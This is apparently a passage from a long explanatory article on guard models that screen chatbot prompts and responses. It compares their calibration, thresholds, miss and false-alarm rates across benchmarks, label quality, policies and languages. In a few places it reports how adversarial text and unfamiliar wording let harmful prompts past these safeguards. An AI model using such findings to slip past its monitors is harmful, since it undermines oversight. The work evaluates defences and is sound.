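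Newer guards have the same problem. On seven datasets, Lek and colleagues measured an average error of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. They argue that a model trained to predict a single word can learn to rely on a few suspicious phrases. When they revealed prompts a tenth at a time, the scores of existing guards often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as such a phrase appeared. Their own guard instead estimates how likely the text would be if it were labeled "unsafe" and if it were labeled "safe", then compares the two. Its calibration error was 8.8%, the lowest of the 13 guards they tested.

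A common repair, temperature scaling, divides both logits by the same number. If they differ by 4, the guard is 98% confident, and dividing by 2 lowers this to 88%. The larger logit stays larger, so no verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5. Hu used this method to reduce calibration error in general-purpose models to between about a third and a sixth of its original size, but he chose the divisor using items from the same test sets. In the earlier study of nine guards, where the divisor was chosen on one dataset and applied to others, most guards improved only slightly and one got worse on responses.

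Confidence can also help an operator decide which verdicts people should review. Hu calculated the effect of having people review the half of each model's verdicts in which it was least confident. The error rate among the remaining verdicts fell from 17% to 8% for Google's Gemma 2, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2 had the lower calibration error, meaning its average confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

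Calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to real traffic if harmful text is much rarer there. Suppose half of the test items are harmful, and nine out of ten items that score 0.9 are harmful. In traffic with 999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, there would be nine harmful items with that score for every 999 harmless ones, so less than 1% of the items scoring 0.9 would be harmful.

### Rare harm and the choice of threshold

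Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guard model catches 84% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

As in the earlier example with 10,000 responses, precision is low because harm is rare. Only 840 of the 10,830 blocked exchanges, or about 8%, are harmful. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each blocked exchange would need 361 hours.

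Operators can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but the guard will then miss more harmful exchanges. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. The next table starts from the same example and assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges form two bell curves of equal width. Real scores won't fit this exactly.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | False alarms | Precision |
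|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 840 | 160 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 591 | 409 | 999 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 345 | 655 | 100 | 78% |

Moving from the first row to the second avoids 8,991 false alarms but adds 249 misses, which is about 36 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Moving from the second row to the third avoids fewer than four for each extra miss. A company that considers one miss as bad as ten false alarms should therefore make the first move but not the second.

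Hu uses a formula for this comparison:

`cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate`

Here `π` is the share of content that is harmful, and `λ` is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. In Hu's tests, OLMo 2 missed 54% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, OLMo 2 is the better choice unless a miss is at least 194 times as bad as a false alarm. So a company that counted both errors equally would choose OLMo 2, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. A better model can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. GPT-4.1 mini made fewer of each than OLMo 2.

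With some guards, the operator has little room to adjust the threshold. In Na's tests, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1, possibly because its reasoning usually contains the conclusion before it generates the verdict. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its original level.

Lowering the threshold may not catch many of the misses either. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) examines detectors for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text to take control of a model. The attacks that one small detector missed had an average score of 0.0107. With an average that low, at most 11% of them can have scored 0.1 or more, so a threshold of 0.1 would still miss at least 89%. Sending uncertain verdicts to human reviewers wouldn't catch many more, because the detector was on average 99% confident that these attacks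 were harmless.

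## How much harmful content guard models miss in tests

Published miss rates for guard models range from almost zero to more than 80%, and a guard that does badly in one test may do well in another. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests in the definition of harm, the number of borderline texts and the number of false alarms allowed.

### Fourteen guards on one test

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 open models on 79,331 English texts. They took material from four public datasets and sorted it using the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They kept eight kinds of harm: violence, hate speech, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and false health information. The test did not cover cybercrime, privacy violations or copyright. Of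 the texts used, 43,393 were labelled unsafe and 35,938 safe.

| Guard model | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| DynaGuard | 8B | 66.6% | 77.2% | 24% |
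| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| EthicalEye | 0.27B | 60.3% | 67.1% | 36% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.11B | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51.1% | 74.0% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11B | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

In tests by Harsh and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed about 7,000 of the unsafe texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard missed about 32,600. The researchers report recall and precision, which can be combined with the counts of safe and unsafe texts to calculate the false-alarm rates.

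The researchers rank the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The last column shows the false alarm rates. Qwen Guard came first but flagged nearly half of the safe texts. PoliteGuard, which Intel built to detect impoliteness, flagged 59% of the unsafe texts and 54% of the safe ones, so it did only slightly better than chance. It still ranks above ShieldGemma, which had less than a quarter as many false alarms.

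A chart in the same paper gives different counts for every model except Qwen Guard. In the chart, gpt-oss-safeguard has a false-alarm rate of about 21% instead of 7%. Those counts would make its precision 59%, but the paper reports 80.7%. The published recall, precision and accuracy are consistent with each other, so the rates in the table above are probably correct.

Size did not predict recall. Their correlation was 0.21, which could easily be chance with only 14 models. Harsh and colleagues suggest that developers may train larger guards to avoid false alarms. Within one family of guards, though, size does seem to help. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on English and Chinese text. The F1 score for prompts rose from 85.5% to 88.4% between the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard, and from 83.5% to 91.2% between two sizes of PolyGuard. Guards from different developers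 have different training data and definitions of harm, and these differences can easily outweigh a difference in size.

A guard's score also depends on how researchers run it. GuardReasoner normally reasons before it gives a verdict, but Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt that asked for one word, and its F1 was 60.4%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists F1 scores between 74% and 89% for the same model on three other sets of prompts. The sets differ, so the missing reasoning can't account for the whole gap, but Harsh and colleagues' test probably understates what GuardReasoner can do.

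### Results by type of harm

The average guard caught 78% of the texts about suicide and self-harm but only 43% of the threats.

| Type of harm | Average of 14 | Qwen Guard | EthicalEye | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 98% | 42% | 82% | 61% |
| Violence | 71% | 98% | 19% | 81% | 37% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89% | 48% | 33% | 34% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89% | 78% | 30% | 27% |
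| False health information | 57% | 82% | 22% | 57% | 22% |
| Harassment | 54% | 78% | 90% | 19% | 23% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76% | 92% | 12% | 9% |
| Threats | 43% | 73% | 44% | 21% | 11% |

EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, was the best of the 14 tested at detecting profanity and harassment but missed four out of five violent texts. MD-Judge had a recall of 99% on violence but 43% on profanity. Overall recall therefore depends heavily on the mix of harms in the test. The suicide category has only 173 texts, all from one dataset.

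Some of the figures are low because the developer didn't build the guard to find that type of content. Llama Guard 4 has no category for profanity, so it is unsurprising that it let through 88% of the profanity. That explanation doesn't apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no fixed categories. Harsh and colleagues gave it written policies for the NIST categories, and it still let through 91% of the profanity and 89% of the threats.

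### What the labels measure

A guard can miss a text because it fails to detect the harm or because its definition of harm differs from the labeller's. Differing definitions are likely an important reason for the misses in this study.

About 85% of the texts, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Their safety labels come from Perspective rather than from people. Perspective is the automated toxicity scorer that wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in the HateCheck tests. For each of seven kinds of toxicity, Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for the opening and for the words that followed. They labelled the text unsafe if the highest of the seven averages was above 0.5.

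Suppose an opening scores 0.2 and its continuation 0.9. The average is 0.55, so the label is "unsafe", although the opening alone is fairly harmless. The study tested guards on prompts only. If a guard saw just the opening, it would be sensible to pass it, but the study would count that as a miss.

Many of the texts are also close to the cut-off. When Harsh and colleagues moved it from 0.4 to 0.6, 37,513 labels, nearly half of the whole test, changed from unsafe to safe. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the recall of Qwen Guard from 71% to 92% and that of gpt-oss-safeguard from 18% to 33%, even though the guards' verdicts stayed the same and only the definition of "unsafe" changed. The three best guards stayed in the same order throughout, so the ranking is more dependable than the recall rates.

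Recall for each dataset supports the same conclusion. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain direct requests for something harmful, and BeaverTails contains human-labelled questions and answers.

| Guard model | HarmBench (103 texts) | StrongREJECT (154) | BeaverTails (11,553) | RealToxicityPrompts (31,583 unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 100% | 55% | 95% | 80% |
| WildGuard | 100% | 100% | 93% | 67% |
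| Llama Guard 4 | 92% | 93% | 63% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81% | 83% | 36% | 20% |

Llama Guard 4 caught more than 90% of the direct requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard more than 80%. Qwen Guard, the overall leader, missed 70 of the 154 requests in StrongREJECT, which Harsh and colleagues attribute to a bias specific to that dataset. These results barely affect the totals, because the two sets of direct requests make up only 0.6% of the unsafe texts.

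gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 36% of the texts in BeaverTails, and this result is harder to dismiss because people labeled the texts. However, the labels apply to a question together with its answer, and other studies use BeaverTails to test guards on responses. A guard given only a harmless question couldn't detect that the answer was harmful. But this would make the test harder for every guard, and Qwen Guard and WildGuard still caught more than 90%.

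The poor result of gpt-oss-safeguard in the 14-model study probably comes mostly from the labels and from the wording of the policies it received. *Exstill* (2026), a technical report on a chip for running small language models, compares the company's own guards with four public ones on the same texts. In that comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard had an average F1 of 86.3% on seven sets of English prompts, against 38.0% in the 14-model study. It also flagged 90.5% of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which a guard that was simply reluctant to flag anything would not do.

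Llama Guard 4's results look more consistent. In the chip company's tests, it had the lowest F1 of the six guards on prompts, 75.8%, and flagged only 10.6% of the 1,000 harmless prompts. Wu and colleagues found that it missed unsafe text much more often than it wrongly flagged safe text. Its low recall therefore partly reflects a real tendency to let harmful content through, even if the 33% figure overstates it.

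### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. In the training data, the controversial label marks texts on which models that leaned towards "safe" disagreed with models that leaned towards "unsafe". An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe.

Harsh and colleagues used strict mode for their main results. In loose mode, Qwen Guard's recall falls from 84.0% to 46.8%, its precision rises from 68.8% to 89.1%, and it would rank tenth instead of first. We can use these figures to calculate how often the guard gave each verdict and how often the texts given each verdict were labelled unsafe in the study.

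| Qwen Guard's verdict | Number of texts | Share labelled unsafe in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 22,800 | 89% |
| Controversial | 30,200 | 53% |
| Safe | 26,400 | 26% |

The guard rated 38% of the test texts controversial, and the study's labels split those texts almost evenly between safe and unsafe. Since so many of the texts were close to the cut-off, a good middle category should split roughly this way. Harsh and colleagues count the controversial texts as unsafe because a filter has to block or allow each one. That is reasonable for a company mainly concerned with missing harmful content, but here it added about 14,000 false alarms while catching about 16,000 more unsafe texts.

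Loose mode also makes the comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard fairer, because both guards then flag about 7% of the safe texts. At that rate, Qwen Guard catches 47% of the unsafe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%. Qwen Guard still matches the study's labels better, but its lead in the share of unsafe texts caught shrinks from 59 percentage points to 22.

The better mode depends on the test. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 90.8% in strict mode and 76.3% in loose mode on Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels. On ToxicChat, which has more permissive labels, its F1 is 69.5% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. The Qwen team thinks risky prompts are labeled harmful in some datasets so that they can be stopped before the chatbot answers, while borderline prompts are labeled safe in others on the assumption that the chatbot will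 answer safely. The choice of mode makes much less difference for responses, where the chatbot has already answered.

### Tests of responses

Recall on prompts is weak evidence of how much harmful text an output filter would let through. The Qwen team tested its guard model and several others on seven sets of English prompts and seven of English responses. The table gives average F1 scores and the scores on SafeRLHF, one of the hardest sets of responses.

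| Guard model | Prompts | Responses | SafeRLHF responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 70.0% | 65.9% | 52.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 75.9% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 87.0% | 74.0% | 63.3% |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 82.9% | 78.1% | 57.6% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 85.8% | 79.9% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 86.2% | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, better mode for each set | 90.0% | 83.9% | 70.5% |

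All the guards did worse on responses. If a guard's precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 83.6% means it misses about one harmful response in six, and an F1 of 67.5% means it misses about one in three.

The Qwen team was testing its own product, and for the headline averages in the last row it used whichever mode scored better on each dataset. An operator would need to label a sample of its own traffic before it could do the same. With one mode for all seven sets of prompts, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2% or 86.3%, depending on the mode, which is slightly below PolyGuard. It still leads on responses, where the choice of mode matters little.

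Competitors have since confirmed these measurements. *Exstill* reports 89.9% on prompts and 83.7% on responses for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, also using the better mode for each set, while the Qwen team had reported 89.3% and 83.7%. For gpt-oss-safeguard on responses, the chip company measured 80.8% and Lenin and colleagues list 80.9%, although their sets of responses differ slightly. This agreement shows that the scores are repeatable on much the same public datasets, but not whether those datasets resemble real conversations.

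Wu and colleagues built a newer test from 5,000 exchanges, with responses from two models and from versions of them edited to stop refusing. Across the 18 guards, the average F1 was 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for responses and 66.3% for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning can describe a harmful method even when the answer declines to give one, which matters in products that show the reasoning to users. The best guard for responses, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. Three AI models voted on most of the labels, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models.

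### Averages over many datasets

An earlier benchmark, GuardBench (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), compared 13 models on 40 datasets. According to Harsh and colleagues, most of the models were versions of Llama Guard or older moderation classifiers. Bassani and Sanchez noted that there was no generally accepted list of what counts as unsafe. To solve this problem, Harsh and colleagues adopted the NIST framework, which gave them one set of category names, but the standard for what belongs in a category still varied by dataset.

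Artificial Analysis benchmarked guards in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested, and describes its analysis as independent. It used 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. Each guard ran with the template its developer recommends. For guards that need a policy, Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one that allows sensitive topics in news, fiction or education. It kept each guard's policy the same across all three datasets, so no guard could gain from adjustments to a particular dataset.

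The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores, and F1 depends partly on the share of harmful prompts in a test set. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 92% on a test set that is half harmful. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic, the same guard would have an F1 of 70%, because false alarms on the many harmless prompts lower its precision. A lower F1 on ToxicChat therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a guard misses more harmful prompts there. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity separately.

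### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Setting every guard to the same false-alarm rate makes recall easier to compare. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released a guard model that scores text in 14 categories of harm. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared it with seven other open models in *Iris Content Guard*. They adjusted each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe items.

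| Model | F1 on requests | Harmful requests caught | F1 on responses | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| Best other model at the 5% limit | – | 66.1% | – | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | – | 81.3% | 48.3% |

The F1 scores come from each model's ordinary verdicts, before the adjustment. On requests, DeepSeek's general-purpose model had almost the same F1 score as Reflection's guard. At the 5% limit, however, DeepSeek's model missed more than half of the harmful requests, while Reflection's guard missed about a fifth. Like the reasoning guard in Na's tests, DeepSeek's model gives scores mostly close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold discards many correct verdicts along with the false alarms.

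Reflection wrote the safety policy, trained its guard on that policy and built the test around it, so the guard's lead may be smaller on other tests. But even the best of the other models missed about a third of both harmful requests and harmful responses, at a false-alarm rate far too high for many products. On harmful requests about chemical weapons, Reflection's guard caught 61.1%, while the best other model caught 65.6%.

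Ovalle and colleagues found that many models now score above 95% on public test sets, and they conclude that several of these sets have become too easy to separate good guards from each other. The scores exclude the 16% of items on which two AI models agreed that the original label conflicted with Reflection's policy. Had those items been included, a guard that followed the policy perfectly would have lost points on about one item in six.

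### How many misses are wrong labels

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on the first HaloGuard model, describes a review of 1,420 errors on English prompts. The reviewers compared each error with the developers' written safety policy and decided whether the guard or the dataset was wrong. They blamed the dataset for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. After they corrected the labels, the smaller guard's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

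Some of the examples are convincing. One dataset labels a request for a joke about men as harmful, and another item is a request for a plan for world domination. Others are more debatable. The reviewers judged a question in Spanish about how to stalk someone's Facebook photos safe because looking at public photos is legal.

The reviewers applied the same policy the guard was trained on, which favours the guard in ambiguous cases. But they agreed that nearly all of its false alarms were mistakes, so they were not just excusing it. People who label safety datasets may tend to mark doubtful prompts as harmful, which would inflate every guard's measured miss rate. The size of this effect is uncertain, because another company's policy would have given a different count.

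### From test sets to live traffic

These figures come from test sets, which contain far more harmful and borderline text than ordinary traffic does, so they don't show what share of harmful text a guard would miss in a particular product. The difference in content can also greatly change the rate of false alarms. *Exstill* cites a month of traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the company's safeguards refused 0.05% of harmless queries, while the guards in the 14-model study flagged between 7% and 54% of the safe texts. Anthropic's classifiers look for a much narrower range of harms, but the main reason for the gap is probably that most real messages are clearly harmless.

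A guard's miss rate in a product may be higher or lower than in tests. If most of the harmful requests are blunt, the guard may catch nearly all of them, as most of the leading guards did on HarmBench and StrongREJECT. It may miss far more than its published average if users mostly write insults and veiled threats, or use wording unlike its training data. A company whose policy differs from the test's will also count different things as misses.

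Companies can measure false alarms on live traffic by reviewing what the filter blocked, but misses are much harder to find. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the guard caught 84% of the harmful ones and missed 160, or about one in 6,200 of the 989,170 exchanges it passed. Someone who read 10,000 passed exchanges at random would expect to find one or two harmful ones, which is too few to estimate a rate. Finding 100 would require reading more than 600,000.

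A company can find some of a guard model's misses with less reading by running a second, more sensitive guard on the text the first one passed and having people read only what the second flags. This won't find harmful text that both guards pass, and there could be a lot of it if they were trained on similar data.

Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to choose their thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations. The sample needs enough harmful items to estimate recall precisely. If it had 50 and a guard caught 42, the guard's estimated recall would be 84%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. That range covers most of the differences between the leading guards in the tests above.

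## Why guard models misjudge text: unfamiliar wording, differing policies and other languages

Some of the misses in these tests come from wrong labels and borderline texts, and others come from the guard itself. Its training may not have covered that kind of text or that language, or its safety policy may allow the content. These causes are hard to separate because a test with new wording often also changes the difficulty or the policy.

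### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points.

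These accuracies are hard to compare because 38% of the public prompts are harmless, but only 7% of the new ones. Recall doesn't depend on that mix, and we can calculate it from Young's other figures to within a few points.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
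| ShieldGemma, 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real. Llama Guard 3 seems to lose 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy held steady, but only at about half. According to Young, it correctly classified 66% of the harmless prompts and 49.9% of the harmful ones. It allowed 12.5% of the harmful prompts, which leaves more than a third of them without a usable verdict. In 11.1% of cases it wrote a long reply, as a chatbot would, instead of classifying the prompt. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did the same in 13.6% of cases. Young suspects that some prompts bring back the behaviour of the general-purpose assistants that developers turned into these guards.

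One explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop is leakage, meaning that its training data included the public test prompts or close copies of them. This can happen by accident when developers collect training data from published sources. The guard can then score well by recognising prompts it has already seen. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small detector had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts. But the detector may have failed because the task was different, since it was built to find prompt injection and the unseen prompts were ordinary harmful and harmless requests.

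The new prompts could also simply be harder. Young describes the public ones as more openly harmful and acknowledges he may have favoured prompts he expected to get past the guards. He also says his results can't prove leakage.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts that match a public set in subject and directness. If recall still fell, difficulty couldn't be the reason. They could also reword the public prompts without changing the meaning, which should barely lower the recall of a guard that hasn't memorised them. A third test could include a guard whose training ended before the public set appeared. If its recall on the new prompts fell as much as the other guards' did, those prompts would probably be harder.

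Young ran none of these tests, but the recall figures provide some evidence. If the new prompts were harder for every guard, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.2 should have caught a smaller share of them than of the public prompts, and they didn't clearly do so. The guards that did best on the public prompts dropped the most on the new ones. That fits leakage, but Qwen3Guard may instead have learned to recognise a common type of prompt without having seen the test prompts themselves. Of the 800 harmful public prompts, 700 are attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for such attempts, while Llama Guard's list of hazards does not.

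A guard whose score drops only slightly in one test may still misjudge other unfamiliar text. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took harmful examples that five guards had all flagged and added text designed to mislead the guards. WildGuard then let through 20% of the examples, and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian let through 93%.

Attempts to build detectors that generalise better have had modest success. *GuardNet* combines several small neural networks. It was nearly perfect on a test with some known leakage, but on the 200 unseen prompts it scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one only about 75% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Mistral, a general-purpose language model with 7.2 billion parameters, achieved 84%. Young recommends testing guards on unpublished prompts, which gives an operator a more realistic miss rate but doesn't improve the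 guard.

### Explicit and implicit harm

A guard may also depend too much on suspicious words. Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 missed 18.9% of texts in explicit harm categories and 83.0% of those in implicit ones. They suggest that the model matches keywords instead of understanding the text.

The first figure matches the guard's average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and the second almost exactly matches its average for harassment, profanity and threats.

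Profanity is an odd example of implicit harm, because swear words are easy to list and a guard that relied on keywords should do especially well on them. EthicalEye has high recall on profanity and low recall on violence, so it looks more like a keyword-based guard than Llama Guard 4 does.

Llama Guard 4's narrower safety policy, which already accounts for the missed profanity, explains its results better. The guard follows a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The list covers violent crimes and self-harm but not harassment in general. But the policy can't fully explain the results, because the guard also missed about 67% of hate speech and 70% of sexual content, which are both on the list.

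Llama Guard 4 also did much worse on RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied most of the profanity and threats, than on BeaverTails, which supplied all the self-harm texts. Part of the gap between explicit and implicit harm therefore comes from differences between the two datasets.

A proper test for keyword reliance would change either the suspicious word or the meaning of the sentence and keep the other fixed. HateCheck's sentences do this, and tests with them showed that trained classifiers often flag a hateful phrase even when the writer is condemning it. Lek and colleagues' finding that guards' scores jump when a suspicious phrase appears is also stronger evidence of keyword reliance than Llama Guard 4's averages.

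The usual fix is to train the guard on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, as the Qwen team did. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* measures the effect of two other training steps but not of the pairs, so their contribution is unknown. Showing the guard more of the exchange seems to help. Kang and colleagues tested guards on whole conversations and on single statements or requests. When the topic was computer code, 12 of 14 guards had a higher F1 on the conversations, and when it was cybersecurity, 13 of 14 did. The average improvement was more than 5%.

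### One text under two policies

Suppose a chatbot tells someone to put all their savings into one company's shares and doesn't suggest speaking to an adviser. The MLCommons list counts unqualified financial advice without a disclaimer as a hazard, so a guard that follows the list should flag the answer, but Qwen3Guard's policy has no category for such advice. Conversely, Qwen3Guard's policy covers deliberate falsehoods about history and government, such as an invented story about a historical event, while the MLCommons categories for defamation and hate speech would cover only some of these falsehoods.

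Test sets differ in the same way. The Qwen team compared guards on prompts from Aegis, which has strict labels, and from OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has more permissive ones. The table shows F1 scores.

| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 91.4% | 68.8% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, loose mode | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 71.5% | 79.5% |
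| ShieldGemma, 9B | 70.3% | 82.1% |

The ranking almost reverses between the two datasets, which wouldn't happen if one were just harder than the other. Qwen3Guard's two modes are the clearest example, because both use the same underlying model.

The gap can be much larger when one policy has a category that others lack. The Qwen team also built a Chinese test on politically sensitive topics, where Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 88.6% on prompts and WildGuard had 17.8%. WildGuard scored 82.0% on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest, so its Chinese wasn't the main problem.

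POLY-GUARD, also called GuardSet-X, is a test set that extends this kind of comparison to specialised fields. It is unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents from regulators, professional bodies and companies, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They had language models write examples that break each rule, along with harmless examples on the same subjects, and tested 19 guards with their default settings. The table shows recall in four areas (GDPR is the European Union's data protection law).

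| Guard | Social media messages | GDPR | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 90.2% | 77.1% | 63.8% |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 81.6% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 3.4% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.6% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's text moderation tool | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last three guards flagged almost none of the harmful text in finance, law or data protection. With default settings, a guard has no rules about insider trading or forged court documents, so a recall near zero may mean only that its policy doesn't cover these harms. ShieldGemma, for example, has just four categories of harm. The experiment doesn't show how well these guards would perform if an operator gave them suitable rules, where the product allows that.

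Wording probably contributed too. In finance, the researchers had a language model rewrite the harmful requests to sound well-intentioned, and tested the guards only on the rewritten versions. The harm was still detectable, since Granite Guardian caught 86% of them. Its F1 of 90.4% implies it wrongly flagged only about 4% of the harmless examples, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones.

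A model can have high recall in this test while also flagging many harmless examples. Llama Guard 4 caught 65.8% of the harmful examples in law, but its F1 of 56.6% implies that it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

One way to improve a guard is to add categories. Kang and colleagues tested four generations of Llama Guard against Instagram's rules, which come from the same company as the guard. The average F1 rose from 29% to 61%, and the F1 on misinformation from 5% to 69%. However, the F1 on hate speech fell from 78% to 73% between the third and fourth generations.

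Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is another fix. The Qwen team measured its effect by training the 4-billion-parameter model with and without it. In loose mode, the label raised F1 from 71.1% to 80.9% on ToxicChat and from 70.2% to 80.2% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. In strict mode, it raised F1 from 86.1% to 90.9% on Aegis. Choosing the wrong mode was worse than having no such label, since loose mode scored only 75.3% on Aegis, compared with 86.1% without the label. The label therefore helps operators who know how strict their policy is.

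### Other languages

RTP-LX is a collection of toxic prompts in many languages, including many with coarse language. Native speakers adapted the Arabic prompts from an English collection and added some of their own. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores:

| Guard model | English | Spanish | Japanese | Arabic | Average of 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 93.9% | 80.3% | 53.1% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
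| NemoGuard, 8B | 95.4% | 78.1% | 53.4% | 21.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 37.6% | 29.5% | 50.2% | 44.4% | 42.7% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 91.2% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 84.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 92.1% | 88.9% | 91.3% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

If everything WildGuard flagged was harmful, its scores mean it caught about 88% of the harmful prompts in English and fewer than 10% in Arabic. WildGuard's developers trained it on English data, so in other languages it depends on what its underlying language model had already learned. This seems to work fairly well for Spanish but poorly for Arabic. The drop was smaller on a set of chatbot responses, where WildGuard's F1 fell from 74.5% in English to 44.4% in Arabic.

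Llama Guard 4 did slightly better in Arabic than in English. Its low scores in every language probably have more to do with its policy, which doesn't cover coarse language as such.

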